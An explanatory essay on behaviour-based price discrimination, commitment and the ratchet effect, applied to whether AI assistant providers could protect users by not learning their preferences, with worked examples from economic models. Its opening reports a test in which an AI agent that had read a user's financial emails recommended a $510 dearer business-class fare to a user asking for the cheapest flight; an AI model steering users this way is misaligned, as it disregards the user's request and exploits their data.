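# Can an AI assistant provider protect users by committing not to learn their preferences?

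## Price discrimination, commitment and exploitation by an assistant

A conversational AI assistant learns a good deal about its user, and some of that knowledge is worth money to anyone who sells things to that person. Since the 1970s, economists have studied a simpler case, in which a seller meets the same buyer more than once and uses what the buyer did the first time to help set terms the second time. They concluded that the seller can be better off if it commits in advance to ignoring what it learns. An assistant's provider, the company that runs it, could in principle make a similar promise not to learn what its users like or can afford.

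Suppose a user asks an assistant for the most affordable flight to Chicago, and the assistant has inferred from earlier conversations that the user is wealthy. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test. An AI agent that knew nothing about the user recommended a $91 economy seat, while one that had read three emails about the user's finances recommended a $601 business-class seat. The $91 seat was still available, and nobody had told the second agent the user's net worth.

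Economists use the word *type* for what a buyer privately knows about their own tastes or willingness to pay. The traveler's type here is roughly how much extra they would pay for comfort, which the agent guessed from emails on another subject. *Price discrimination* means charging different people different prices for the same product made at the same cost, a definition that *Purchase history and product personalization* (Doval and Skreta, 2022) takes from the older literature. The White House's *The Economics of Big Data and Differential Pricing* gives cinema discounts for senior citizens as an everyday example. The Chicago case involves no price discrimination under this definition, because the fares were the same for everyone and a business-class seat is a different product from an economy one. Instead, the agent changed which option it put forward. This is *steering*, which means changing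 what a user sees or hears recommended while prices stay the same. Steering is older than AI assistants. According to The Conversation, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2012 that the travel site Orbitz was showing more expensive hotels to people browsing on Mac computers.

Neither practice is necessarily bad for the buyer. A rich traveler may well prefer business class, and an assistant that remembers this is doing its job, unless the traveler has just asked for the cheapest fare. *Exploitation* means using knowledge about a user to gain at that user's expense, compared with what would have happened without the knowledge. It therefore requires both a user who loses and someone who gains, such as a provider that earns commission on the more expensive ticket.

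Some buyers also gain from price discrimination. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2022) ran randomized pricing experiments with business customers of ZipRecruiter, an online recruitment company, and used the results to calculate a price for each customer. They estimated that these personalized prices would raise profit by 19% over the most profitable single price. More than 60% of customers would benefit, and smaller firms tended to be among them. Total consumer surplus, the difference between what customers were willing to pay and what they paid, would still fall, because the customers with the highest willingness to pay would lose more than the others gained. A rule against using the data would have protected those customers but raised the price for most of the others.

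### One seller, one buyer, two sales

A simple example illustrates the commitment problem. A seller meets a buyer twice and can supply one unit each time at no cost. The most the buyer would pay is the same both times, but the seller knows only that it is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. If they met only once, the seller would charge $50, sell half the time and earn $25 on average.

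Now suppose the seller remembers whether each buyer accepted the first offer. A buyer who refused at $50 must be willing to pay less than that, so the seller's best second offer to them is $25. A buyer willing to pay $60 can anticipate this. Buying twice at $50 would leave them $20 better off, but refusing once and then buying at $25 would leave them $35 better off, so they refuse. If only buyers willing to pay well above $50 still accept the first offer, the seller can infer that anyone who accepts is very keen and raise the second price for them, which gives buyers even more reason to hold back. Economists use the term *ratchet effect* for buyers holding back, or demanding payment in advance, because revealing a high valuation now brings worse terms later.

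Fudenberg and Villas-Boas (2005), in *Behavior-Based Price Discrimination and Customer Recognition*, work out where the process settles. Write *a* for the opening price, *n* for the later price to someone who refused it, and δ for the weight that both sides put on the second sale, from 0 (they ignore it) to 1 (it counts as much as the first). A buyer who is only just willing to accept the first offer, with willingness to pay *θ*, gets no surplus from the second sale, because the seller will then charge exactly *θ*. For that buyer the gain from accepting must equal the gain from waiting:

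*θ* − *a* = δ(*θ* − *n*)

The best later price for people who refused is half of *θ*. The most profitable opening price then puts *θ* at (2 + δ)/(4 + δ) of the top valuation. *θ* is $50 when nobody cares about the second sale (δ = 0) and rises to $60 when the second sale counts as much as the first (δ = 1).

With δ at 1, the seller opens at $30. Buyers who would pay $60 or more accept, and the rest refuse. At the second sale, the seller charges $60 to those who accepted and $30 to those who refused. The opening price has to be low to compensate keen buyers in advance for revealing that they would pay more. The seller earns an average of $45 over the two sales. It would have earned an average of $50 if it could have committed to charging $50 both times, whatever the buyer did.

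A promise not to cut the price would help the seller if buyers believed it, but the seller will want to break it when the second sale comes. A buyer who turned down $50 is still willing to pay something less, so the seller loses a profitable sale by refusing to cut the price. Buyers know this and don't believe the promise. This is an example of *limited commitment*, the inability to bind oneself today to ignore information that one will benefit from using tomorrow.

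Fudenberg and Villas-Boas add that a seller need not lose by recognizing its customers when buyers are short-sighted and look only at today's price. With short-sighted buyers, the seller's best opening price in the same example is about $57, which gives the following comparison.

| | First price | Second price after a purchase | Second price after a refusal | Seller's average profit | Total paid by someone who buys twice |
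|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller commits to ignore the first sale | $50 | $50 | $50 | $50 | $100 |
| No commitment, buyers look ahead | $30 | $60 | $30 | $45 | $90 |
| No commitment, short-sighted buyers | $57 | $57 | $29 | $57 | $114 |

The last column is a little surprising. When buyers look ahead, those who face the $60 second price pay less overall than under the committed price because they had $20 off the first time, although the second price alone looks like exploitation. No buyer in this example is worse off for the seller's knowledge, and it is the seller who would benefit from a binding promise. When buyers are short-sighted, those who buy twice lose $14 and the seller profits from what it knows. This is only one set of numbers, but it suggests looking for harm where people don't look ahead. For example, a person who mentions a bonus to an assistant in March is probably not thinking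 about the fare it will recommend in June.

### What the early results established

In 1979, Nancy Stokey proved the first important result, that a monopolist who can commit to all its prices in advance does best by charging the ordinary monopoly price throughout, even though it could charge eager buyers more and cut the price later. In her model, the seller offers everyone the same price at any given time. Hart and Tirole (1988), in *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, studied a seller who trades repeatedly with the same buyer, learns about that buyer over time, and may be unable to commit to not exploiting what it learns. With full commitment, Stokey's conclusion still holds, and the seller chooses not to price discriminate.

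The shortest proof is in *Conditioning Prices on Purchase History* (Acquisti and Varian, 2001), a working paper published as a journal article in 2005. Suppose half of all buyers would pay $100 per purchase, the other half would pay $40, and each can buy twice. A flat price of $100 earns an average of $100 per buyer, since only the high-value half buy, and a flat price of $40 earns $80. A seller that discriminates sells one unit to each low-value buyer at $40 and two units to each high-value buyer. It can charge a high-value buyer at most $140 in total, because that buyer could instead pass for a low-value one, buy a single unit at $40 and keep $60 of surplus. The average profit is therefore $90 per buyer, halfway between the profits from the two flat prices. This holds for any two valuations and any mix of buyers, so one of the flat prices always earns at least as much as discriminating.

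Without the ability to commit, the seller discriminates anyway, because doing so is profitable at the second sale. Acquisti and Varian find that this does not reduce profit when the low flat price was already the best policy. When the high price was best, some high-value buyers refuse the first offer, hoping for a lower price later, and profit falls.

How much the seller's profit falls without full commitment depends on whether the seller can recognize the buyer. Liang's lecture notes on *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* give Hart and Tirole's ranking for a service that the buyer pays for period by period, when the high price is the best flat policy. A seller who recognizes returning buyers and cannot commit earns the least. If the two sides can sign a long-term contract but cannot rule out renegotiating it, the seller earns something in between. If buyers are anonymous, a seller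 who cannot commit earns as much as one with full commitment.

Stokey's conclusion requires buyers and seller to be equally patient and tastes to stay constant. Banchio and Yang (2021), in *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Commitment*, let tastes drift over time. A seller with full commitment can then gain by letting the second price depend on the first purchase, but it would prefer to offer a loyalty discount, with a lower price for people who bought before. Without commitment, the seller won't keep to that plan, because a purchase shows that the buyer is keen and the seller will want to charge more. Under their assumptions, the seller then earns no more than it would by posting all its prices in advance. Banchio and Yang point to class-action lawsuits over loyalty programs at AutoZone, Staples and AT&T as a sign that real firms do go back on such schemes.

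Acquisti and Varian describe an exception that is closer to what an assistant does. Sometimes a seller can use what it learned at the first sale to provide a better service at the second, such as a good recommendation or a faster checkout. Price discrimination can then be profitable even for a seller with full commitment, provided high-value buyers value the improvement proportionally more than other buyers do. High-value buyers could still hide who they are, but they would lose the better service. An assistant that remembers its user provides this kind of service, so the early results don't prove that providers will want to avoid learning users' preferences.

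### Four promises that sound alike

"We won't use your data against you" can mean several things. A provider might promise not to receive information in the first place. Hart and Tirole's seller with anonymous buyers is in this position, but it is hard for an assistant to match because the request itself contains information. Or the provider might promise to delete each conversation when it ends. That would prevent the March bonus from influencing the June flight, but it wouldn't protect someone who mentions the bonus and asks for the flight in the same conversation.

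A provider could instead promise not to infer, meaning that it holds the text but does not work out things the user never stated. In the Chicago case, this is the promise that would have mattered, because the agent could read the emails and drew its own conclusion about the traveler's wealth. It is also the vaguest promise, because an assistant has to infer something from a request to answer it.

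Finally, a provider might know that a user is rich and promise not to use that knowledge. Stokey's seller makes a similar promise when it fixes its prices in advance. Acquisti and Varian suggest that a shop can make the promise believable by posting prices publicly, so anyone can check that they are the same for everybody, but they also note that shops get around this with personal coupons. Posted prices don't prevent steering. Each fare to Chicago was the same for every user, but the assistant still recommended one to the traveler that cost $510 more.

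If a provider never receives a piece of information, it doesn't need to promise not to keep or use it. A provider can still receive information it has promised not to keep or use, and a user is unlikely to be able to tell whether it ignores that information or uses it sparingly.

A seller can also stay ignorant by arranging the sale so that the buyer's choice reveals nothing. Laffont and Tirole (1988) found that the ratchet effect produces a great deal of *pooling* early in a relationship between a regulator and a firm. Under pooling, different types end up with the same thing, so their choice does not reveal their type as it would under *separation*, where each type gets its own product. Doval and Skreta's seller pools buyers deliberately by offering fewer products. Whether an assistant's provider can protect its users in a comparable way, by committing not to learn their preferences, depends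 on whether knowing less would reduce exploitation, whether the provider would want to know less, and what could hold it to the promise once the knowledge became valuable.

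## How a seller can commit not to learn by offering fewer products

A seller that cannot promise to ignore what it learns about customers can still limit what it learns by offering fewer products. If a shop stocks ten grades of printer, the grade a customer picks reveals a lot about how much they care about quality, and the shop can use that when it sells them ink. If it stocks only two, customers with quite different tastes buy the same printer, so the shop learns less from their choice. Doval and Skreta worked out when a seller would narrow its range for this reason and which products it would drop. Buyers don't always benefit, and in the first example below they lose more than the seller does.

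### Two products linked only by information

The seller makes two sales to the same buyer. The first product, say a printer, can have any quality *q* and costs *cq*²/2 to make, so each further improvement costs more than the one before. The second product, say ink, comes in one version and costs nothing to make. The buyer's type *θ* measures how much they care about quality, so a buyer of type *θ* would pay up to *θq* for quality *q*. Types are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

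At the second sale, the buyer values the ink at either a high amount, *v*_H, or a low amount, *v*_L. They don't know which when they buy the printer, but the probability of the high value is *θ*. A buyer of type 0.9, who cares a lot about printer quality, has a 90% chance of placing the high value on ink. Nothing else connects the two sales, and a better printer doesn't make ink more useful in this model, so the seller's only reason to look at the first purchase is to work out how much it can charge for the second. Both sides weight the two sales equally.

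A price of *v*_L for the ink always sells. A price of *v*_H sells only to buyers with the high value, so on average it earns *v*_H multiplied by the chance that the buyer has it. The seller's best guess of that chance is its *posterior mean* of *θ*, its average estimate of the buyer's type after seeing what the buyer did. It therefore charges *v*_H when the posterior mean is above

μ̄ = *v*_L/*v*_H

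and *v*_L when the posterior mean is below it. At exactly μ̄ the two prices earn the same, and Doval and Skreta let the seller pick the one it would have preferred in advance.

Since only the average matters, the seller can influence the price it later charges by choosing which buyers to group together. Suppose *v*_L is 80% of *v*_H. The seller would charge the high price to a buyer it knew to be type 0.9. But if buyers of types 0.7 and 0.9 are equally common and all take the same printer, their average is 0.8, and the seller is willing to charge them all the low price.

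### What a seller with commitment would do

A seller that knew each buyer's type would give them the quality at which a further improvement costs exactly what it is worth to them, which is *θ*/*c*. A seller that doesn't know types gives most buyers less. Suppose it slightly raises the quality meant for type *θ*. That buyer will pay *θ* more per unit of quality. But everyone with a higher type, a share 1 − *θ* of all buyers, now finds that printer more tempting and needs a discount to stay with their own. The net gain per unit of quality is *θ* − (1 − *θ*), or 2*θ* − 1. The seller stops where this equals the cost of a further unit, *cq*, so

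*q*(*θ*) = (2*θ* − 1)/*c* for types above 1/2, and zero for everyone else.

Quality zero is free and worthless, so those buyers in effect go without a printer. Mussa and Rosen published this solution in 1978 for a seller with only one sale to make.

Similar reasoning settles the price of ink. If the seller offers type *θ* the low price instead of the high one, it can also sell to the buyers of that type who turn out to have the low value, a share 1 − *θ* of them, and each such sale is worth *v*_L. The saving that type *θ* expects to make on ink costs the seller nothing, because it can add that amount to the price of the printer. However, the deal also becomes more tempting to everyone with a higher type, again a share 1 − *θ*, since they are more likely to have the high value and enjoy a saving of *v*_H − *v*_L. The net gain is

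(1 − *θ*)(2*v*_L − *v*_H).

Whether this is positive doesn't depend on *θ*. A seller with commitment therefore charges everyone the same price for ink. It charges the low price if *v*_L is more than half of *v*_H, and the high price if *v*_L is less than half.

The seller will want to abandon this plan when the second sale comes. Each buyer with a type above 1/2 has chosen a different quality, so the seller knows these buyers' exact types, but the plan requires it to ignore that information. If it promised everyone the low price, it will want to charge *v*_H to buyers with types above μ̄. If it promised the high price and μ̄ is above 1/4, it will want to cut the price for people who bought no printer, because their types average 1/4.

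A seller without commitment learns that two buyers differ whenever it gives them different printers. Doval and Skreta let the seller use any selling procedure, including one in which buyers report their type to a machine that passes on only part of the report. Even then, the seller sees which printer each buyer ends up with. So the better it tailors the first product to each buyer, the more it knows about them at the second sale.

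### Dropping cheap products to keep the later price high

When *v*_L is less than half of *v*_H, the seller wants to keep charging the high price for ink. That price is the best one to charge buyers who own a printer, since their types are all above 1/2. It also suits buyers without a printer if their average type is high enough. If μ̄ is 1/4 or less, it is, and the seller can carry out its original plan in full. If μ̄ is between 1/4 and 1/2, Doval and Skreta find that the seller removes the cheapest printers from its range, provided that quality is costly enough to produce. The seller raises the cut-off for buying a printer from 1/2 to 2μ̄, so some moderately keen buyers also go without one and bring the group's average type up to exactly μ̄.

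For example, suppose *v*_H = 1, *c* = 1 and *v*_L = 0.4. With commitment, everyone above type 0.5 buys a printer, and the price of ink is 1 for everyone. The printer meant for type *θ* has quality 2*θ* − 1 and sells for *θ*² − 0.25. A buyer of type 0.7 pays 0.24 for a printer that is worth 0.28 to them. Buyers' surplus, averaged over all buyers, is 1/24, or about 0.042. The seller earns 1/12 from printers and 1/2 from ink, a total of about 0.583.

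The seller would not keep the price of ink at 1, because that earns only 0.25 on average from each person without a printer, while a price of 0.4 earns 0.4. To remove the reason to cut the price, the seller drops every printer with a quality below 0.6. Now everyone below type 0.8 goes without a printer, their average type is 0.4, and a price of 1 earns as much from them as a price of 0.4. The remaining printers each cost 0.09 more than before, because buyers can no longer switch to the cheaper models that were dropped. The price of the best printer rises from 0.75 to 0.84. Average profit falls to 0.565, and the buyers' average surplus falls to 0.015.

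Buyers lose nearly two-thirds of their surplus in this example even though the seller doesn't price discriminate. Everyone faces the same price for ink, and it is the price they would have faced anyway. Buyers lose because the seller offers fewer products to avoid learning their preferences.

The seller could instead have kept selling the full range at the old prices. Suppose buyers then expected it to cut the price of ink to 0.4 for anyone without a printer. The keenest buyer gets a surplus of 0.25 from the best printer but would save 0.6 on ink by going without one, and all the other buyers would also do better without. But if nobody buys a printer, the people without one have an average type of 0.5, and the seller has no reason to cut the price. One stable outcome is that buyers below 0.8 go without and the seller cuts the price for 19% of them, just enough to leave a buyer of type 0.8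 indifferent between buying a printer and going without. The seller then earns 0.547 and buyers get a surplus of 0.069, more than four times what they get when the seller offers fewer products, although the same people go without a printer in both cases.

### Dropping mid-range products to keep the later price low

When *v*_L is more than half of *v*_H, the seller would like to charge everyone the low price for ink, but it is tempted to charge the keenest buyers more. It could avoid identifying them by selling the same printer to everyone above some type, but then it couldn't sell its best printers to the people who value them most. In the one-firm version of the model, Doval and Skreta find that the seller instead pools buyers on both sides of μ̄ by offering them a single mid-range printer and removing the models just below and just above it. It still sells top-end printers to the keenest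 buyers and charges them the high price for ink.

Take *v*_L = 0.8, with *v*_H and *c* still at 1. With commitment, the printers are the same as before and everyone pays 0.8 for ink. Buyers get an average surplus of 0.1417 and the seller earns 0.8833. Without commitment, the seller has to decide how wide to make the pool. Say it stretches a distance *d* on either side of 0.8. Giving all these buyers the same printer costs the seller 4*d*³/3 in lost profit. For each buyer above the pool, charging 1 for ink instead of 0.8 costs it (1 − *θ*)(2*v*_L − *v*_H), the expression derived earlier, and these losses add up to 0.3(0.2 − *d*)². The total is smallest when

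4*d*² = 0.6(0.2 − *d*),

which gives a *d* of about 0.114. Types from 0.686 to 0.914 therefore share a printer of quality 0.6 and pay 0.8 for ink, while higher types get their own printers and pay 1 for ink. Profit falls to 0.8791.

The buyers' average surplus rises very slightly, to 0.1429. Nothing changes for buyers below 0.686. Buyers in the pool gain, some because they get a better printer and others because they pay less for a worse one. For example, a buyer of type 0.9 used to pay 0.56 for a quality of 0.8 and now pays 0.377 for a quality of 0.6. Buyers above 0.914, about 9% of the total, lose. The seller cuts the price of their printers by 0.183 to make up for the more expensive ink, but the keenest buyer will pay 0.2 more for ink and ends up 0.017 worse off.

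| | Who buys which printer | Price of ink | Buyers' average surplus | Seller's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *v*_L = 0.4, with commitment | Types above 0.5, each with their own quality | 1 | 0.042 | 0.583 |
| *v*_L = 0.4, without commitment | Types above 0.8, each with their own quality | 1 | 0.015 | 0.565 |
| *v*_L = 0.8, with commitment | Types above 0.5, each with their own quality | 0.8 | 0.1417 | 0.8833 |
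| *v*_L = 0.8, without commitment | Types above 0.5, but those from 0.686 to 0.914 share quality 0.6 | 0.8 up to type 0.914, then 1 | 0.1429 | 0.8791 |

The seller offers fewer products in both cases because that is its most profitable remaining option when it can't commit. How buyers fare is a side effect. They do badly when the seller pools them to justify a high price and can do slightly better when it pools them to justify a low one.

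### Where the solution breaks down

The gap above the mid-range printer also keeps buyers from taking a discount meant for someone else. Suppose the seller in the second example kept its full range and charged 1 for ink to everyone above type 0.8. A buyer at 0.8 would lose an expected 0.16 on ink, so the seller might take 0.16 off every printer of quality above 0.6. Buyers between 0.6 and 0.8 would then move up to claim the discount, since they are less likely to want ink at the higher price, while those between 0.8 and 1 would rather buy the printer of quality 0.6 and keep the cheaper ink. Doval and Skreta compare this to the "take the money and run" strategy in Laffont and Tirole's work on regulated firms.

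A big enough jump in quality solves the problem. A buyer who moves up gains *θ* times the jump but loses *θ* times 0.2 in expected savings on ink. If the jump is larger than 0.2, keener buyers find the move more attractive, so they are the ones who make it. In the second example, the next printer after quality 0.6 has quality 0.83, a large enough jump of 0.23.

For other valuations, the jump is too small. Doval and Skreta first solve an easier problem without this requirement, then check whether the solution satisfies it. When *v*_L is more than half of *v*_H, the solution satisfies it if μ̄ is at least 1/2 + *c*/4. With *c* = 1, *v*_L must be at least 75% of *v*_H.

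There is a similar limit when *v*_L is less than half of *v*_H. As μ̄ approaches 1/2, the seller has to drop more and more printers to keep the price of ink high. If μ̄ is close enough to 1/2, or quality is cheap to produce, it would rather separate out the least keen buyers, sell them ink at the low price, and pool only the remaining buyers who go without a printer. But people in both groups leave with nothing. Those facing the high price for ink would want money up front to make up for it, and the least keen buyers would then pose as members of that group to collect the money. The condition for avoiding this is

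2*c* ≥ (4μ̄ − 1)²/(1 − 2μ̄).

With *c* = 1, the condition holds until μ̄ reaches about 0.405, so the first example, at 0.4, barely meets it. Between 0.405 and 0.75, the seller can't carry out the scheme that Doval and Skreta derive. They don't work out what it would do instead, because their mathematical tools don't extend to that case. The seller would presumably still have reason to limit what it learns, but the model gives no exact range of products there and no figures for how buyers would fare.

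### Ignorance as self-discipline

Doval and Skreta compare their seller to a person who avoids information out of self-control. *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Carrillo and Mariotti, 2000) studies someone deciding whether to consume something that may affect their future welfare. The person can find out how large the effect is without effort or expense, but they can't bind their future self, whose priorities will be different. For example, a smoker might have quit because they believe smoking is very dangerous. If they read up on it and learned that the danger was somewhat smaller, they might start again, even though their present self would still advise against it. They may therefore prefer not to read. Carrillo and Mariotti call this strategic ignorance and show that, in their model, everyone involved is better off than if the person had learned everything.

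In that model, "everyone involved" means the same person at different times. A seller's ignorance also affects other people, so the comparison explains why a seller would choose not to know but doesn't show that its customers will benefit. Competing firms can also have a reason to learn less from purchases. *The Perils of Behavior-Based Personalization* (Zhang, 2011) finds that forward-looking competitors design their products so that purchase histories reveal less, because using that information would make their products too alike.

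Doval and Skreta's seller offers fewer products only because its buyers look ahead, which creates the ratchet effect. If buyers in the second example considered only the printer purchase, the seller would have no reason to avoid learning their types. It could offer its full range at the usual prices, learn every printer owner's type, and charge 1 for ink to every owner whose type is above 0.8. Its profit would rise to 0.903, more than it could earn with full commitment, and the buyers' average surplus would fall from 0.142 to 0.106. Doval and Skreta say that how much the seller reduces its range depends on how forward-looking buyers are, and they leave the case of buyers with different levels of sophistication to future work.

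### When another firm makes the second sale

The July 2022 version discussed so far has a single seller. In the version published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in spring 2026, Doval and Skreta split the seller into two firms. An upstream firm sells the printer, and a downstream firm sees which printer the buyer chose and sets the price of ink. The upstream firm offers a narrower range of printers than it would if it could also set the price of ink. An assistant that sends users to merchants is more like this arrangement than like a single seller.

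The details are in a July 2023 manuscript, which Doval (2023) lists on a CV as forthcoming in that journal. Doval and Skreta add a number γ, between 0 and 1, for the share of downstream profit that reaches the upstream firm. This share could be a commission for referring the buyer or a fee for the data. When γ is 1, the results are the same as for the single seller. (The manuscript prints one condition for this case, μ̄ ≥ 1/2 + *c*/4, with the inequality reversed, but its proof agrees with the 2022 text.) When γ is 0, the upstream firm earns nothing from ink sales, but it still cares about the price of ink, because buyers who expect to pay more for ink will demand cheaper printers.

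In the first example, where *v*_L is 0.4, the upstream firm prunes its range just as the single seller did. The outcome changes in the second example, where *v*_L is 0.8. If γ is 0.2 or less, the upstream firm gains too little from letting the downstream firm identify keen buyers, so it drops every printer with quality above 0.6 and sells the 0.6 model to everyone above type 0.6. The downstream firm then can't tell which of them are keen, and everyone pays 0.8 for ink. If γ is above 0.2, the upstream firm's share is large enough for it to bring back the top-end printers and accept that their buyers will pay 1 for ink.

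The manuscript also considers an upstream firm that can hide purchases from the downstream firm. Doval and Skreta find that the upstream firm would hide purchases completely and sell its full range of printers, even if it could sell the data for all of the profit that the downstream firm made from it. The second example shows why. The downstream firm would earn an extra 0.020 on average by recognizing buyers above type 0.8 and charging them 1 for ink. But these buyers are a fifth of the total, and each would want at least 0.16 off the price of a printer, which would cost the upstream firm at least 0.032 on average.

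Whether buyers gain from this privacy depends on what the downstream firm would charge without any data. The results for the two examples with γ = 0 are below.

| | Buyers' surplus, purchases hidden | Buyers' surplus, purchases visible | Upstream profit, purchases hidden | Upstream profit, purchases visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *v*_L = 0.4 | 0.042 | 0.015 | 0.083 | 0.065 |
| *v*_L = 0.8 | 0.142 | 0.152 | 0.083 | 0.073 |

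When *v*_L is 0.4, privacy nearly triples the buyers' surplus. When it is 0.8, privacy makes buyers worse off on average, and none gains. The price of ink is then 0.8 with or without privacy. If the downstream firm can see purchases, the upstream firm protects its customers from a higher ink price by selling them all the same fairly cheap printer. If it can hide purchases, it no longer needs to do this and goes back to charging keen buyers more for better models. The upstream firm gains from privacy at both values of *v*_L.

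The two-firm version also changes the benchmark. If the upstream firm could dictate the price of ink but kept only part of the profit from it, in cases like the first example it would offer cheaper ink to people who had bought better printers. This is like the loyalty discount that Banchio and Yang's seller would offer if it could commit. Doval and Skreta compare it to business-class tickets, which include drinks that economy passengers pay for. A downstream firm that sets its own price won't honor such a discount.

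The exact product ranges in the examples depend on types being evenly spread, but Doval and Skreta show more generally that any price list that leads to different prices for ink must leave a gap in the range of printers. This holds as long as the chance of having the high value rises with type at a steady or increasing rate. The gap has to be large enough to compensate buyers who move up the range for the more expensive ink.

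The paper also considers two remedies other than privacy. The upstream firm could sell the printer and ink as a bundle, which fixes the price of ink before buyers reveal anything. Competition could also work. If at least two firms can supply the ink at no cost and compete on price, none of them can charge keen buyers more, however much it knows about them, so the upstream firm can sell its full range of printers again. Competition doesn't help if the ink has to come from one particular supplier, for example because no other cartridge fits the printer.

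## When a seller's ignorance helps buyers and when it hurts them

Buyers can benefit when a seller can't commit to ignoring what it learns about them. In the earlier example of two sales at no cost, people who buy twice pay $10 less in total when the seller can't commit, and buyers willing to pay between $30 and $50 buy one unit instead of none. The average buyer's surplus is $32.50, compared with $25 when the seller commits to charging $50 both times. *Price Discrimination Based on Buyers’ Purchase History* (Gavious and Segev, 2017) shows that this extends to longer series of sales. When valuations are evenly spread, every type of buyer is better off if the seller can't commit, and so is society as a whole.

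Over many sales, this can leave the seller with very little. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales* finds that, when valuations are evenly spread, a seller without commitment earns no more in total from a long series of sales than from a short one. If the seller can commit to not raising the price after a purchase, that alone makes its revenue grow in proportion to the number of sales. Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues (2017) show in *Repeated Sales with Multiple Strategic Buyers* that almost any revenue is possible with a single buyer and no commitment, but only the outcome with zero revenue survives the usual tests of plausibility. They call this a market failure. A seller that expects to earn nothing has no reason to enter the market, so buyers benefit from its weakness only while it earns enough to stay in business.

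Other models change one assumption at a time, and the answer for buyers often changes with it.

### Buyers who can't see whether the seller tracks them

In the cases so far, buyers know whether the seller will remember them. Li, Li and Wang's *Transparency of Behavior-Based Pricing* keeps the same two sales, but the seller decides before the first one whether to buy a system that recognizes returning customers. Buyers know what the system costs but not whether the seller has bought it.

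If buyers could see whether the seller tracked them, it would charge everyone $50 twice and not track them, even if tracking were free. But if buyers merely trust the seller not to track them, it can charge $50 at the first sale, secretly record who refused, and offer those people $25 at the second. This raises its profit by an average of $6.25 per buyer. Buyers can foresee this, so the seller can't credibly commit to not tracking them unless tracking costs at least $6.25 per buyer.

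When tracking is cheaper, the seller can still convince buyers that it won't track them by opening at a low price. If the opening price is *p*, everyone who refuses it values the product at less than *p*, and the seller's best later offer to them is *p*/2. Recognizing them adds *p*²/400 to average profit, so the seller lowers *p* until this gain is no more than the cost of tracking. When tracking costs less than about $1.50, the price cut needed is too large to be worth making, so the seller tracks buyers, and they expect it to.

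| Cost of tracking, per buyer | Does the seller track? | First price | Second price | Buyers' average surplus | Seller's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below $1.50 | Yes | $30 | $60 or $30 | $32.50 | $45 minus the cost |
| Just above $1.50 | No | $24.50 | $50 | $41 | $43.50 |
| Above $6.25 | No | $50 | $50 | $25 | $50 |
| Any cost, but buyers can see the decision | No | $50 | $50 | $25 | $50 |

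Buyers do best in the second row, where the seller doesn't track them but has to cut its price to convince them of that. A rule that makes sellers disclose tracking moves everyone to the last row, which raises profit and, unless tracking was already too expensive, lowers buyers' surplus. Li and colleagues conclude that a disclosure rule meant to protect consumers could hurt them. Their conclusion assumes that buyers who can't see the tracking still work out when it would be profitable. If buyers suspected nothing, the seller wouldn't need to offer them a discount.

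The promise is also harder to believe if tracking lets the seller serve returning customers better, as an assistant's memory might. If the better service is worth $5 to each of them, tracking has to cost $8.75 per buyer, instead of $6.25, before buyers will trust a seller that charges $50.

### A promise to discriminate only some of the time

A seller needn't choose between always using information and never using it. Ananthakrishnan, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Can Arise Endogenously in an Economic System with Learning Agents*, consider a seller that can publicly commit to looking at buyers' behavior with some probability α. Some buyers have a high valuation and the rest a low one. Before they see a price, they do something that may give them away, such as choosing between an expensive water bottle and a slightly worse cheap one. A high-value buyer can hide by taking the cheap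 bottle, at a personal cost *c*. Hiding saves them the difference between the two valuations, Δ, but only if the seller is looking. It is therefore worthwhile when αΔ is greater than *c*, and the most the seller can look without making anyone hide is

α* = *c*/Δ.

This is also the seller's most profitable promise. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' simulations use valuations of 5 and 15 and a hiding cost of 5, so the seller looks half the time. Each buyer who hides also costs the seller 5, for example because the seller ends up selling a cheaper bottle. The table shows average results for two shares of high-value buyers, with these numbers in dollars. Low-value buyers get no surplus in any of these cases.

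| | Seller never looks | Seller looks half the time | Seller always looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% high-value: seller's profit per buyer | $5 | $6 | $4 |
| 20% high-value: surplus of a high-value buyer | $10 | $5 | $5 |
| 50% high-value: seller's profit per buyer | $7.50 | $8.75 | $6.25 |
| 50% high-value: surplus of a high-value buyer | $0 | $0 | $2.50 |

When high-value buyers are rare, a seller that never looks charges everyone $5, and high-value buyers benefit a lot from its ignorance. The partial promise doesn't help them, because although they stop paying to hide, they pay the high price half the time, and the seller keeps the entire gain. When half the buyers are high-value, a seller that never looks charges everyone $15, so its ignorance doesn't help them.

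The $2.50 in the last column depends on high-value buyers hiding half the time, although each would do better by always hiding. If they all did, the seller would charge $15 to everyone who looked like a low-value buyer, and the gain would disappear. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that these buyers can end up with less in simulations, because other prices that are worse for them earn the seller just as much.

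They also ask whether reputation could replace a formal commitment. In a repeated version, new buyers arrive each round and judge the seller by the prices it charged earlier buyers. If the seller evaluates its past prices by assuming that buyers would have behaved the same way whatever it charged, it will conclude that it should always discriminate, and it can end up with the profit in the last column. If it instead accounts for how buyers would have reacted, it can earn as much as a seller with commitment. This works only if buyers know what other people paid and how they behaved, which requires an auditor or some kind of crowd-sourcing.

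### Changing tastes and costly search

When tastes change, a seller with too much commitment power can be worse for buyers than one with too little. Banchio and Yang give an example with a buyer whose valuations of two goods are unrelated, each equally likely to fall anywhere between $100 and $200. The seller's best posted price is $100 for each good. Everyone buys both, the seller earns $200, and the average buyer keeps a surplus of $100.

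Now suppose the seller can make any binding promise. It charges $150 for the first good and commits to charging $100 for the second if the buyer accepts and $200 if they refuse. Even the least keen buyer accepts, because they expect to gain $50 on the second good. The seller earns $250 and the buyer's average surplus is halved. Without commitment, the seller would cut the second price to $100 for someone who had refused, so the threat of charging $200 wouldn't work. In this case, buyers are better off with a seller that can't commit to using what it learns.

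The ratchet effect can also disappear if people who want the first good tend not to want the second. Suppose each buyer would pay $200 for one good and $100 for the other, and the seller doesn't know which good each buyer prefers. The seller can charge $200 for the first good, then offer the second for $100 to those who bought the first and $200 to those who didn't. Buying the first good lowers the price of the second, so nobody has a reason to hold back. The seller earns an average of $250 per buyer, compared with $200 from posted prices, without any commitment.

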